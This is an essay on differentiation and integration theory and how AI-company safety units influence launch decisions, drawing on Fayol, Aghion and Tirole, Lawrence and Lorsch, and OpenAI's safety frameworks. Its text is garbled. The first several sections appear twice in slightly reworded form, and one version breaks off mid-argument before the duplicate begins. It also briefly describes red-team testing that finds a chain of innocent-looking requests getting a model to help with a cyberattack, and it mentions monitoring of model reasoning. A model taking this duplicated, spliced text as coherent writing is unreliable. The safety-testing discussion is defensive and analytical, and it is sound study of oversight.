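# Differentiation and integration theory and the influence of safety units in firms

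## Line units, staff units and what counts as influence

Differentiation and integration theory deals with a side effect of specialization. When a firm divides its work among departments, each department adapts to its own task, so people in different departments come to differ in their goals, how far ahead they look, how they deal with colleagues and how much they rely on formal rules. Organization theorists call this differentiation. The departments' work still has to fit together, and integration is the quality of the collaboration between them. Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch of Harvard Business School set out the theory in 1967, within a larger body of research on how firms coordinate specialists and why managers heed some and ignore others.

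The research concerns any firm that employs experts who do not run the business, such as lawyers, auditors and quality inspectors. Companies that build the most capable AI models now also employ such experts in safety units, whose task is to find, assess or reduce the harm that the firm's products or operations could cause. Organization theory offers some help in working out when such a unit changes what its company does.

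Suppose a company plans to release a new model on a Tuesday. On the Thursday before, a tester in the safety unit finds that a short series of innocent-looking requests gets the model to help with a cyberattack it should refuse. The tester's manager thinks a proper fix would take two weeks. But the head of product is in charge of the launch and has promised the date to customers, and the product team has worked toward it for months. The safety unit cannot move the date, but it can describe the fault, argue for a delay, propose a narrower release, or take the matter to the chief executive, who may have an hour to spend on it.

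The case is invented, but David Robinson, who worked on real launches at OpenAI, has described similar pressure. He spent three and a half years at the company and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches. He then resigned, and in October 2026 he published an essay arguing that the sprint from launch to launch leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. This is one departing employee's judgment of one company, though he was well placed to form it.

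### Line, staff and the rule of one boss

A line unit makes or sells the product and answers for its results. In an AI company, the line units are the teams that train the models and those that turn them into products. A staff unit advises, checks or supports line units without directing their work. ("Staff" in this sense does not mean employees in general.) The safety unit in the example is a staff unit, and the head of product runs a line unit.

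The classical rule for arranging such units came from Henri Fayol, a French mining executive who wrote one of the first general theories of management. HRM Guide's *Human Resource Management* quotes his principle of unity of command: "an employee should receive orders from one superior only." Fayol expected a firm that broke the rule to lose authority, discipline and stability. He considered dual command one of the worst mistakes in management because it made subordinates hesitate and caused conflict between managers.

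Two of Fayol's other views are hard to reconcile with this rule. He favored specialization, and Lumen Learning, a publisher of course texts, quotes his claim that a manager always concerned with the same matters gains ability, sureness and accuracy. He also thought that no single manager could know enough to run a large firm. In the extracts on the University of Alberta's *General and Industrial Management* page, he concludes that managers must "fall back on the staff." So Fayol wanted both experts and a single chain of orders, and these conflict when an expert disagrees with the managers in that chain.

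Under unity of command, an engineer on the product team takes orders only from the head of product. If a safety specialist tells the engineer to disable a feature, this is either an order, which gives the engineer two bosses, or advice, which the engineer may ignore. The strictly correct route is for the specialist to report the fault upward until the report reaches someone who commands both units, in this example the chief executive, who then sends an order down the other side. This takes time, the finding loses detail at each step, and the chief executive knows less about the fault than the tester and less about the launch than the head of product.

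Firms usually settle for something in between, such as a right for specialists to see documents, a right to comment before a decision, or a requirement that they sign a form. A required signature fits poorly with the classical scheme, because a specialist can stop the work by withholding it but has no authority to direct the work. The line manager is held responsible for a late launch immediately and by name, while the specialist is worried about a harm that may never happen. Unsurprisingly, the sociologist Melville Dalton, who studied industrial plants from the inside, found a good deal of conflict between staff and line managers.

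### What a safety unit in an AI company does

OpenAI has published its procedures in some detail, and they give a concrete picture of the work. Other companies may divide it differently.

One task is testing for dangerous capabilities. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* (April 2025), testers look for abilities that could lead to severe harm in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. They run automated tests and compare the scores with thresholds fixed in advance. Because an attacker would try to get around the model's refusals, they test a version that rarely refuses and give it the best supporting software available. They still treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If the automated scores leave doubt, they can add slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to misuse the model.

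Safety units also do alignment research, which aims to make models act as their developers intend and to detect when they do not. Part of this research is on how well an overseer can spot misbehavior from a model's written reasoning and actions, a property OpenAI calls monitorability. They also work on safeguards, which include training a model to refuse harmful requests, watching for misuse, limiting who gets access, and confining a model during training so that it cannot reach the internet.

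OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal use by employees, and release to outsiders), with a safety review required before a model moves from one to the next. Safety work continues after release, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 includes a plan for investigating and reporting incidents. It covers, among other things, risks that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

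A safety unit can do little of this alone. Testers need a copy of the model early enough to act on the results, and a version that rarely refuses may require separate training. Only the training team can readily supply these. A filter on dangerous requests has to go into a product that another team builds and runs. Monitoring also uses computing power that line units want for other purposes. OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing power, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

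Safety work may span several units. Under its first framework, of December 2023, OpenAI had its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, collect proposed safeguards from at least four other teams, including Security and Policy Research. In August 2026 the company denied press reports that it had disbanded the Preparedness team. Line and staff are also harder to tell apart here than in a factory. A researcher who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is helping to make the product, and may later advise on whether it is ready.

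### Four things that people call influence

People who say that a safety unit "has influence" may mean that it has the right to decide, that it sees the relevant information, that others ask for its advice, or that it changes decisions. Any one of these can be true without the others.

Formal authority is the right to decide. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards for each major model and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides whether to launch and which remaining risks to accept. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster." A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. The group does make the final decision on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework. OpenAI's *Frontier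 Governance Framework* refers readers to the same rules for details of who governs deployment, although it also includes a promise that could imply a veto, not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The rules may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026.

People with little formal authority can still influence decisions, as the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) showed in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguished formal authority from real authority, or effective control over decisions. In their model, a boss and a subordinate must choose one of several projects that look alike at the start. With effort, the boss learns what each project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. If the boss learns, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate learns,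 she accepts his proposal, because a blind choice could be much worse and his favorite is usually worth something to her too. His proposal therefore prevails with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If a busy boss informs herself 20% of the time and a diligent subordinate does so 90% of the time, his proposal prevails 72% of the time, although she keeps the right to overrule him.

By the same formula, a subordinate whose preferred project is worth *b* to him gains (1 − *E*)*b* for each unit increase in *e*. The more often the boss informs herself, the less reason he has to find anything out. Aghion and Tirole conclude that real authority for subordinates encourages initiative but reduces the boss's control. Overload and urgency both increase that authority, since they leave her less time to investigate.

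I doubt we can infer that a safety unit gains power over an overloaded chief executive as a deadline approaches.

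## Line units, staff units and what counts as influence

When a firm divides its work among departments, each department adapts to its own task, and people in different departments come to differ in their goals, how far ahead they look, how they deal with colleagues and how much they rely on formal rules. Organization theorists call this differentiation. The departments' work still has to fit together, and integration is the quality of the collaboration between them. Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch of Harvard Business School set out differentiation and integration theory in 1967, within a larger body of research on how firms coordinate specialists and why managers heed some specialists and ignore others.

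The research concerns any firm that employs experts who do not run the business, such as lawyers, auditors and quality inspectors. Companies that build the most capable AI models now employ such experts in safety units, whose task is to find, assess or reduce the harm that the firm's products or operations could cause. Organization theory offers some help in judging when such a unit changes what its company does.

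Suppose a company plans to release a new model on a Tuesday. On the Thursday before, a tester in the safety unit finds that a short series of innocent-looking requests gets the model to help with a cyberattack. The tester's manager thinks a proper fix would take two weeks. But the head of product controls the launch and has promised the date to customers, and the product team has worked toward it for months. The safety unit cannot move the date, but it can describe the fault, argue for a delay, propose a narrower release, or take the matter to the chief executive, who may have an hour to spend on it.

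The case is hypothetical, but at least one person who worked on real launches has described similar pressure. David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 of its launches. He has since resigned, and he argued in an October 2026 essay that rushing from launch to launch leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Robinson's account is one former employee's judgment of one company, and OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

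### Line, staff and the rule of one boss

A line unit makes or sells the product and is responsible for the results. In an AI company, the line units are the teams that train the models and the teams that turn them into products. A staff unit advises, checks or supports line units without directing their work. The safety unit in the example is a staff unit, and the head of product runs a line unit.

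The classical rule for arranging such units came from Henri Fayol, a French mining executive who wrote one of the first general theories of management. HRM Guide's *Human Resource Management* quotes his principle of unity of command: "an employee should receive orders from one superior only." Fayol expected a firm that broke the rule to lose authority, discipline and stability. He ranked dual command among the worst mistakes in management because it made subordinates hesitate and caused conflict between managers.

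Two of Fayol's other views are in tension with this rule. He favored specialization, and Lumen Learning, a publisher of course texts, quotes his claim that a manager always concerned with the same matters gains ability, sureness and accuracy. He also thought that no single manager could know enough to run a large concern. In the extracts on the University of Alberta's *General and Industrial Management* page, he concludes that managers must "fall back on the staff." Fayol therefore wanted both experts and a single chain of orders, which becomes difficult when an expert disagrees with a manager in that chain.

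Under unity of command, an engineer on the product team takes orders from the head of product. If a safety specialist tells the engineer to disable a feature, this is either an order, which gives the engineer two bosses, or advice, which the engineer may ignore. To follow the principle strictly, the specialist has to report the fault upward until it reaches someone who commands both units, in the example the chief executive, who then sends an order down through the product unit. This takes time, the finding loses detail at each step, and the chief executive knows less about the fault than the tester and less about the launch than the head of product.

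Firms usually settle for something in between, giving specialists a right to see documents, a right to comment before a decision, or a form that they must sign. A required signature fits awkwardly into the classical scheme, since a specialist can stop the work by withholding it but has no authority to direct the work. Line managers are also held personally responsible for a late launch as soon as it happens, while specialists worry about a harm that may never happen. It is not surprising that the sociologist Melville Dalton, who studied industrial plants from the inside, found a good deal of conflict between staff and line managers.

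### What a safety unit in an AI company does

OpenAI has published its procedures in some detail, and they give a concrete picture of the work. Other companies may divide it differently.

One task is testing for dangerous capabilities. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* of April 2025, testers look for abilities that could lead to severe harm in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. They run automated tests and compare the scores with thresholds set in advance. Because an attacker would try to get around the model's refusals, the testers use a version that rarely refuses, along with the best available supporting software. They still treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Where the automated scores leave doubt, they can add slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to misuse the model.

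Safety units also do alignment research, which aims to make models act as their developers intend and to detect when they do not. They work on safeguards too, such as training a model to refuse, watching for misuse, limiting who gets access, and blocking a model's internet access during training.

According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use by employees, and another before its release to outsiders. Safety work continues after release, and the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 includes a plan for investigating and reporting incidents. The risks the framework covers include a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

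A safety unit can do little of this alone. Its testers need the model while there is still time to act on the results, and they may need the training team to make a version that rarely refuses. A filter on dangerous requests has to go into a product that another team builds and runs. Monitoring uses computing power that line units want for other purposes. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

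Safety work may span several units. Under OpenAI's first framework, of December 2023, the Preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks and collected proposed safeguards from teams such as Security and Policy Research. By August 2026 senior staff in existing teams were responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), though OpenAI denied having disbanded the Preparedness team. Line and staff are also harder to tell apart here than in a factory. A researcher who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is helping to make the product, and may later advise on whether it is ready.

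### Four things that people call influence

People who say that a safety unit "has influence" may mean that it has the right to decide, that it sees the relevant information, that others ask for its advice, or that it changes decisions. A unit can have one of these kinds of influence without the others.

Formal authority is the right to decide. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards for each launch that the framework covers and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a person they name then decides whether to launch and which remaining risks to accept. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster." A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. The group does make the final decision on whether the framework covers an ambiguous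 case. OpenAI also promises in its *Frontier Governance Framework* not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. This could imply that someone holds a veto, but OpenAI refers readers to the rules above for details of who governs deployment. Those rules may change, since OpenAI was rewriting them in August 2026.

A unit with little formal authority can still influence decisions. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority from real authority, which they defined as effective control over decisions. In their model, a boss and a subordinate must choose one of several projects that initially look alike. With effort, the boss learns what each project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. If the boss learns, she picks the project she likes best. If only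 the subordinate learns, she accepts his proposal, because a blind choice could be much worse and she can expect to gain something from his favorite. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If a busy boss informs herself 20% of the time and a diligent subordinate does so 90% of the time, she accepts his proposal 72% of the time, although she keeps the right to overrule him.

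If the subordinate's preferred project is worth *b* to him, each small increase in *e* raises his expected benefit by (1 − *E*)*b* times that increase. So the more often the boss informs herself, the less reason he has to find anything out. Aghion and Tirole conclude that real authority for subordinates encourages initiative but reduces the boss's control. Overload and urgency both increase subordinates' real authority, since they leave the boss less time to investigate.

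The model does not show that a safety unit gains power over an overloaded chief executive as a deadline approaches, because a launch differs from the model in two respects. The boss in the model has only one subordinate, whereas the chief executive in the example hears from the head of product as well as the safety unit. And in the model, a boss who knows nothing and hears nothing does nothing. When a launch already has a date, doing nothing usually means that the launch goes ahead, so a lack of time favors the head of product. A rule that no launch can proceed without a safety review reverses this default, at least if an unfavorable review can stop the launch. The rule does much less if it only requires the review to take place.

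Access to information does not confer the right to decide. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations that will assess its models. They receive, as needed, unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and conversations with the researchers, according to extracts from OpenAI's announcement reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This extensive access does not by itself let them decide whether a model launches. One of the four, Apollo Research, also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Influence also depends on timing. Aghion and Tirole remark that company directors and outside members of thesis juries usually have to approve a document if they waited to receive it before getting involved. A safety unit that first sees a model a week before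 launch is in much the same position.

Line managers may also ask for a unit's advice when no rule requires it. They often do so because they find the advice useful, but a manager may also want a name on file if something goes wrong. The influence of advice depends partly on whether the listener can check it. Aghion and Tirole call information "hard" if the other party can verify it at no cost and "soft" if it is only a suggestion. The tester's series of requests is hard information, because the head of product can type it in and watch the model comply. The estimate that a fix needs two weeks is soft, and so is the judgment that real attackers would find the same weakness. The argument about the launch will probably depend on these softer claims.

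The fourth meaning is real influence, the extent to which a unit changes decisions from what they would otherwise have been. It can be hard to see. If the head of product delays the launch because a data center is late, the safety unit has had no influence, even if its memo recommended a delay. If the launch goes ahead on the planned day, the unit may still have had a lot of influence, for example by persuading the engineers two months earlier to leave out a riskier feature. Line managers may also drop a plan because they expect the unit to object, in which case there is no written objection.

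### How researchers measure influence

The cheapest way to measure influence is to ask managers in each department to score how much say every other department has over certain decisions, then average the answers. This captures informal influence that organization charts don't show, and it allows comparison across many firms. But the scores measure reputation. Respondents may repeat the official ranking or rely on their memory of one loud dispute, and a unit that does its work early and quietly tends to score too low.

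Researchers can instead work from records, following each recommendation from the memo to the final decision and counting how many the firm adopted. OpenAI, for example, undertakes to document the reports that go to its Safety Advisory Group and the group's decisions and reasoning. But a unit that recommends only what line managers will accept would get a perfect score. OpenAI expects the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible," which is reasonable management but makes the adoption rate nearly useless as a measure of influence. Public records leave out even more. When OpenAI slowed work on its next model in August 2026 after tests of the model's cyber capabilities, The Next Web pointed out that the company had not said who made the decision, so outsiders could not credit any particular unit with it.

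Observation is the most direct way to study the process. A researcher who spends months inside a firm, as Dalton did, can see which objections managers take seriously and which ones specialists drop before the meeting. But one person can study only a few sites, people may behave differently in front of an observer, and the firm chooses whom to let in. AI companies guard their unreleased models closely, so independent studies of this kind will probably be rare there.

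None of the three methods shows what would have happened without the safety unit. A researcher could estimate this better by asking line managers to write down their intended decision before they hear the unit's advice, then comparing it with what they later do. This would still miss cases where managers had already scaled back their plans because they expected an objection, so it would understate the influence of the units that line managers take most seriously.

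### Contingency theory

Fayol and other classical writers looked for principles that would hold in every organization. Contingency theory, which emerged in the mid-twentieth century, holds that the best structure depends on the task and the environment. *A Formal Model of Organizational Structure* (Malone, 1986) lists the conditions its main theorists studied. Joan Woodward studied production technology, such as batch or mass production. James Thompson studied how tasks depend on one another, for example whether work passes in one direction or back and forth between units. Lawrence and Lorsch studied whether the environment was stable or turbulent. On this view, a single chain of command might suit a plant that makes the same product every year but fail in a company where training, product and safety teams have to adjust to each other every week. *Central Perspectives and Debates in Organization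 Theory* (Astley and Van de Ven, 1983) classes contingency theory among the theories in which managers mainly react to outside conditions. It contrasts these with a "strategic choice" view, in which managers have real latitude and may design a structure more for political than technical reasons. If critics who hold this view are right, a safety unit's place in the company may depend less on what its task requires than on which executives wanted it there.

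## Differentiation and integration: the Lawrence and Lorsch model

Lawrence and Lorsch compared departments within firms, while many other contingency theorists compared whole firms, because they thought a single firm could face several environments at once. Researchers in a manufacturing company deal with science, salespeople with customers, and plant managers with machines, materials and costs. Some of these are much more predictable than others, so the departments that handle them well will probably work in different ways.

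Lawrence and Lorsch published the research twice in 1967. Their article, *Differentiation and Integration in Complex Organizations*, covers six firms that made plastics. According to Talking About Organizations, a podcast on classic works of management, the data came from questionnaires and interviews with senior executives, and the departments studied were sales, production, and research and development. *Organization and environment* (Lawrence and Lorsch, 1967) widened the comparison to ten firms by adding two food companies and two container makers. In each added industry, one company was doing well and the other poorly.

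### How they measured the differences between departments

The researchers first assessed how uncertain each department's environment was by asking executives how clear the available information was, how sure people could be about cause and effect, and how long it took to learn whether a decision had been right. In plastics, science was rated the most uncertain environment and production the most certain, with the market in between. A chemist might wait years to learn whether a line of research would succeed, while a plant manager could tell fairly quickly whether a batch was good. Container makers faced steadier conditions, and uncertainty varied much less between their departments.

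They then compared the departments on four dimensions. One was goals, meaning what managers pay attention to when making decisions. Managers picked the criteria that mattered most to them from a list that included customers' needs, production costs and contributions to scientific knowledge. Sales managers tended to pick the customer items and plant managers the cost items.

For time horizon, managers estimated how much of their working time went to matters that would affect profits within a month, a quarter, or a year, or over one to five years. Production managers worked mostly on short-term matters and researchers on long-term ones.

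The measure of how managers relate to others was less direct. It came from the psychologist Fred Fiedler, who asked people to think of the colleague they had found hardest to work with and rate that person on pairs of opposites, such as friendly and unfriendly. Fiedler took a harsh rating to mean that the rater cares mainly about the task, and a kinder one to mean that the rater cares more about the relationship. Psychologists have argued for decades about what this score measures, and it is probably the weakest of the four measures.

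Formality concerns the department's structure rather than its managers' attitudes. Lawrence and Lorsch scored it by how many people reported to each manager, how many levels of management there were, how often and in how much detail superiors reviewed results, and how much formal rules mattered. Production departments were the most formal and research departments the least.

A firm's differentiation score combines the gaps between its departments on all four dimensions, so a department is differentiated only in relation to others. A research group that plans five years ahead is highly differentiated from a sales team that plans only months ahead, but hardly at all from another research group.

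To measure integration, Lawrence and Lorsch had managers rate the relationship between each pair of departments on a seven-point scale, from full unity of effort to relations that could hardly be worse. They measured performance by the change in profits and sales over the previous five years and the share of current sales from products introduced in that period.

### What they found in each industry

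The book gives these scores for the stronger and weaker performers, with higher numbers meaning wider gaps between departments or better collaboration:

| Industry | Firm | Differentiation | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastics | High performer | 10.7 | 5.6 |
| Plastics | Low performer | 9.0 | 5.1 |
| Food | High performer | 8.0 | 5.3 |
| Food | Low performer | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Containers | High performer | 5.7 | 5.7 |
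| Containers | Low performer | 5.7 | 4.8 |

A research group does better work if its members can look several years ahead, ignore this month's sales and work without many rules. A production department does better if people follow procedures and notice at once when costs rise. Forcing the two to work alike would make at least one of them worse at its job, and the more their environments differ, the greater the harm.

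But the same differences make it harder for the departments to work together. A researcher and a plant manager discussing a new plastic disagree about what counts as success and how soon it should come, and may also find each other's manners irritating. Within most of the plastics firms, the pairs of departments that differed most tended to have the worst relations.

In plastics and food, the high performer had both wider gaps between its departments and better collaboration across them than the low performer. This differs from the trade-off between distinct specialists and good collaboration that the two steps above suggest. *Hospital Organizational Structure and Information Processing*, a later study of delays in hospital decisions, interprets the result in much the same way, saying that companies that combined high differentiation with high integration seemed best equipped to adapt to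 change.

To achieve this combination, the high-performing plastics firm gave 22% of its managers posts whose main purpose was to integrate other departments. In the high-performing food firm, 17% of managers held such posts. The high-performing container firm had none, and its managers coordinated through the ordinary hierarchy, written plans and direct conversation. The two container firms were equally differentiated, at a low level, but the better performer was more integrated. So a firm may need many special integrators if its departments face very different conditions, but has little use for them if its departments all face similar, predictable conditions.

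A different tradition of research treats the division of labor as a way to reduce conflict. *Content and process*, a review of work on conflict and decision making, explains that managers who each handle a limited set of goals do not have to reconcile all of the firm's goals at once. This works as long as the firm can keep most dependencies inside its subunits. A plastics firm could not do this when it developed a new product, because the product had to be scientifically possible, cheap to make and attractive to customers. An AI company cannot easily do it either, because its safety unit depends heavily on the training team.

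### What made integrators effective

An integrator is a person or unit whose job is to get differentiated departments to make joint decisions. The plastics firms had whole departments for this, while the successful food firm relied more on individuals. The weaker plastics firms also had integrators, so having them was not enough. Lawrence and Lorsch looked at what distinguished the integrators who succeeded.

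Effective integrators fell between the departments they served on the four dimensions. In a plastics firm, they thought further ahead than the sales managers but less far than the scientists, and they gave weight to both science and the market. If integrators think entirely like salespeople, the researchers will treat them as salespeople. An integrator with balanced goals need not propose a compromise and may well conclude that the researchers are right.

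The source of integrators' influence also mattered. Managers in the more effective firms said they listened to integrators because the integrators knew the subject. In the less effective firms, integrators depended more on their formal position or their closeness to senior management. Both kinds of influence can win an argument, but a manager who gives way only because the integrator is close to the chief executive learns nothing about the problem and may well stop sharing information with the integrator.

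Effective integrators also believed that their rewards depended on the joint result. Integrators who are rewarded for individual achievements, or for pleasing one department head, have a reason to take sides or avoid the hardest disputes.

*New Management Job: The Integrator*, a companion article in *Harvard Business Review*, reported that the more effective integrators had a stronger need for affiliation, which psychologists define as a wish for close and friendly relations with others. This trait fits the job, but it also carries a risk that the article does not resolve. People who value friendly relations may be tempted to avoid arguments, and research on conflict suggests that avoiding them is a mistake.

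### Confronting, smoothing and forcing

The researchers gave managers a list of proverbs and asked how well each one described the way people in the firm dealt with disagreements. From the answers they distinguished three ways of handling conflict.

People who confront a conflict discuss the disagreement and the relevant facts openly until they find the best answer for the firm. Those who smooth it over stress what they agree on and leave the disagreement alone. Forcing means whoever has more power imposes a decision. In all three industries, the high-performing firms relied more on confrontation than the low-performing ones did.

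A plausible explanation is that these ways of handling conflict differ in how much information they use. When a plant manager and a researcher disagree about whether a new plastic is ready, each knows something the other does not. Smoothing over the disagreement leaves both sets of knowledge unused. If the plant manager forces the decision, the firm uses only what the plant manager knows. Confrontation at least gives the firm a chance to use both, though it takes more time and goodwill than many firms have before a deadline.

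The best level of management for settling disputes also varied. In the successful plastics firm, managers well below the top had a lot of influence because they had the detailed knowledge. In the successful container firm, senior executives had more influence because the business was fairly simple and they could understand all of it. If the theory is right, a chief executive who personally settles every dispute about a complicated product probably knows too little to settle many of them well.

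### A safety unit and a training team

Suppose that, in the invented launch from the previous section, fixing the cyberattack fault requires more training, so the work falls to the team that trains the model. The scores below are also invented, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Dimension | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 7 | Training team | Safety unit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Only performance and schedule count | Only preventing harm counts | 2 | 6 | 4 |
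| Time horizon | Results within a month | Results over several years | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Relating to others | The task comes first | The relationship comes first | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Formality | Few rules, loose review | Many rules, close review | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The total gap is 11 out of a possible 24. The scores reflect each team's task. The training team gets results from automated tests within hours or days, so it can change course quickly and has little use for written procedure. The safety unit deals with harms that may appear long after release, if they appear at all, and it fixes its thresholds in advance so that nobody can move them once the results are in. Its members also depend on other teams, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms. A single score for the unit leaves out some variation, since a tester before a launch thinks in days and an alignment researcher may think in years.

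The safety unit's environment is the more uncertain one on the three questions about uncertainty. It is often unclear what a test result implies about real attackers, and feedback can take years. According to the theory, the two groups should therefore differ a good deal.

Suppose the company tires of the friction and makes the safety unit more like the training team. It moves the testers into the team, pays them a bonus for on-time launches, and asks them to report only faults that someone can fix before the date. The safety scores fall to 3, 3, 2 and 3, and the total gap shrinks from 11 to 2. Meetings become pleasant, but the testers now have little reason to spend three days trying long chains of innocent-looking requests, so they may never find the fault. If one of them does, the two-week fix takes too long for the fault to be reported under the new rule, so it goes on a list of known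 issues. The company has lost the different view of the model that the unit was there to provide.

Suppose instead that the company leaves the safety unit as it is, with its own goals and its own floor, and assigns nobody to work between the two groups. The tester finds the fault and writes a 40-page report that rates it "severe" on a scale only the safety unit uses. The training team receives the report on Friday but can't tell from it which training examples to change. The testers didn't know that the team had stopped changing the model two weeks earlier. Each group concludes that the other isn't serious. The company launches the model on Tuesday with the fault still in it, as it did when the safety unit was absorbed.

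The example changes if the company adds an integrator who has trained models and spent a year testing them. Her scores are around 4, 4, 3 and 4. The company judges her on how the model does in the six months after release, including any incidents. Several weeks before the launch, she gives the testers an early version of the model, so they find the same fault while there is still time for a two-week fix. She asks the tester to turn the report into example requests that the team can train on.

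The two sides may still disagree, for instance because the added training makes the model refuse legitimate security work. They could smooth the matter over by agreeing to "monitor the issue," or force it by asking the chief executive for a ruling based on a short summary. Instead, the integrator shows both groups the tester's requests and the team's measurements of lost performance. They agree to release a version that gives detailed help with attacks only to verified security professionals. The safety unit has changed what the company does without having the power to stop the launch.

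The integrator is less of a solution than the example suggests, because she would be hard to find. Few people have done both kinds of work well. A company short of skilled trainers will also want her to train models.

### How well the theory has held up

The sample is small, with ten firms in total and only four in the food and container comparisons. If integration were unrelated to performance, the better performer would still score higher on integration in all three industries about one time in eight. Some of the differences are also small, such as the 0.3 points on a seven-point scale between the high and low performers in food.

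The direction of causation is also uncertain. Managers rated their own firm's collaboration, and those in a growing, profitable company may recall past conflicts more favourably than those in a shrinking one. A profitable firm can also afford to put 22% of its managers in integrating posts. The researchers studied each firm at only one point in time, so they could not observe whether good integration came before good results. The measures also overlap somewhat, because a firm that launches many new products has almost certainly got its departments to work together.

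Critics have also questioned the scale used to measure uncertainty. In *On the Measurement of the Environment* (1973), Henry Tosi, Ramon Aldag and Ronald Storey compared managers' answers to the scale, collected in a range of firms, with how much the firms' markets, technology and income had actually fluctuated. If the scale worked, managers in volatile conditions should have reported more uncertainty. The correlations were close to zero or negative, and the answers to the scale's questions were not very consistent with one another.

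The result could mean that the scale is faulty, or that managers' sense of uncertainty is separate from the volatility of their industry. An experienced manager in a volatile market may feel quite sure of what to do. *Structural Contingency Revisited* treats uncertainty as a property of the situation, which is uncertain when the decision makers lack information about it. On that definition, asking managers how sure they feel measures uncertainty indirectly at best.

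The problem with the scale weakens the more specific claim that each department's style should match the uncertainty of its own environment, because that claim depends on the scale. It does little harm to the broad contrast between the plastics and container industries, since few people would dispute that plastics was the less settled business in the 1960s.

In *The Relevance of the Structural-Contingency Model for Organizational Effectiveness* (1975), Johannes Pennings tested the general idea behind contingency theory on 40 branch offices of an American brokerage firm. The theory predicts that offices whose structure suits their local environment will do best. But Pennings found that some features of structure went with good results whatever the environment, and that the match between structure and environment added little.

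This is a setback for contingency theory, but it tests differentiation and integration only indirectly. The offices all did the same work for the same firm, so their environments varied much less than those of a research laboratory and a factory. A branch office also has few departments to differentiate. Pennings showed that fit may not matter much among similar units, but not whether it matters between units as different as a safety team and a training team.

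Later scholars have kept the two central ideas but become less sure what integration means. *Dusty Books?* (Hinings, Greenwood and Meyer, 2018) revisits the 1967 book alongside two older classics of organization theory. *Organization Design* (Joseph, Baumann and colleagues, 2019) still names dividing an organization into subunits and coordinating them as the central problems of the field. The volume includes a chapter by Xavier Castañer and Mikko Ketokivi, *Toward a Theory of Organizational Integration*, whose title implies that the theory was still incomplete half a century later.

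Part of the difficulty is that the seven-point rating combines two reasons departments may fail to collaborate. They may want different outcomes, or they may want the same outcome but not know how their work fits together. In the example, the training team may not care about the fault, or it may care but receive a report it cannot use. An integrator who translates reports solves the second problem, but the first may need different incentives or a decision by someone above both groups.

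Researchers have also become more careful to separate integration from the arrangements meant to produce it. *Developing a conceptual framework to facilitate inter-organizational partnership in disasters*, which draws on healthcare research, distinguishes structural integration, such as shared teams or a hired care coordinator, from functional, normative, interpersonal and process integration. Shared structures do not guarantee integrated activity, and some joint activity arises without a formal arrangement. An AI company that announces a joint safety and training committee has therefore changed its structure, but not necessarily how the two groups work.

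Coordination also differs from control. Zapala (2025), in *Designing for Balance*, reports that a 2025 review by John Joseph and Metin Sengul treats the two together as one of four approaches to the study of organization design. In that review, coordination concerns how interdependent units combine their efforts, and control concerns who makes decisions and sets direction. Zapala finds that many studies use the terms almost interchangeably. The distinction matters a lot for a safety unit, which is supposed to help the training team and also check its work. A high rating for collaboration could mean that the two groups handle disagreements well or that the safety unit has stopped disagreeing. Distinguishing these cases requires a separate measure of differentiation, which is a good reason to keep the 1967 practice of measuring both differentiation and integration.

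### When a safety unit gains or loses influence

Lawrence and Lorsch measured the success of firms, not the influence of specialists, and they did not study safety units, so applying their work to a safety unit is an extrapolation. A specialist unit can change a decision only if it knows or values something that the line unit does not, which requires differentiation. Its knowledge must also reach the people who decide, in a form they can use and from someone they believe, which requires integration. A safety unit should therefore gain influence when it keeps its own goals and time horizon and has integrators whom the training side trusts, and lose influence when either is missing.

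An outsider could judge differentiation by whether the company promotes safety staff for reasons other than on-time launches, and whether some of them work on problems that will outlast the next model. Signs of integration include having people who carry findings between the groups and whom the training team would be glad to hire. An integrator who relies on the chief executive's support will probably lose influence when the chief executive turns to something else. A unit with good integrators should also see models well before the launch date.

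The two failures look different from outside. An isolated unit issues warnings that line managers ignore, and eventually someone resigns or complains in public. An absorbed unit gets along with line managers, who adopt nearly all of its recommendations, so the adoption rate would make it look more successful than the isolated unit.

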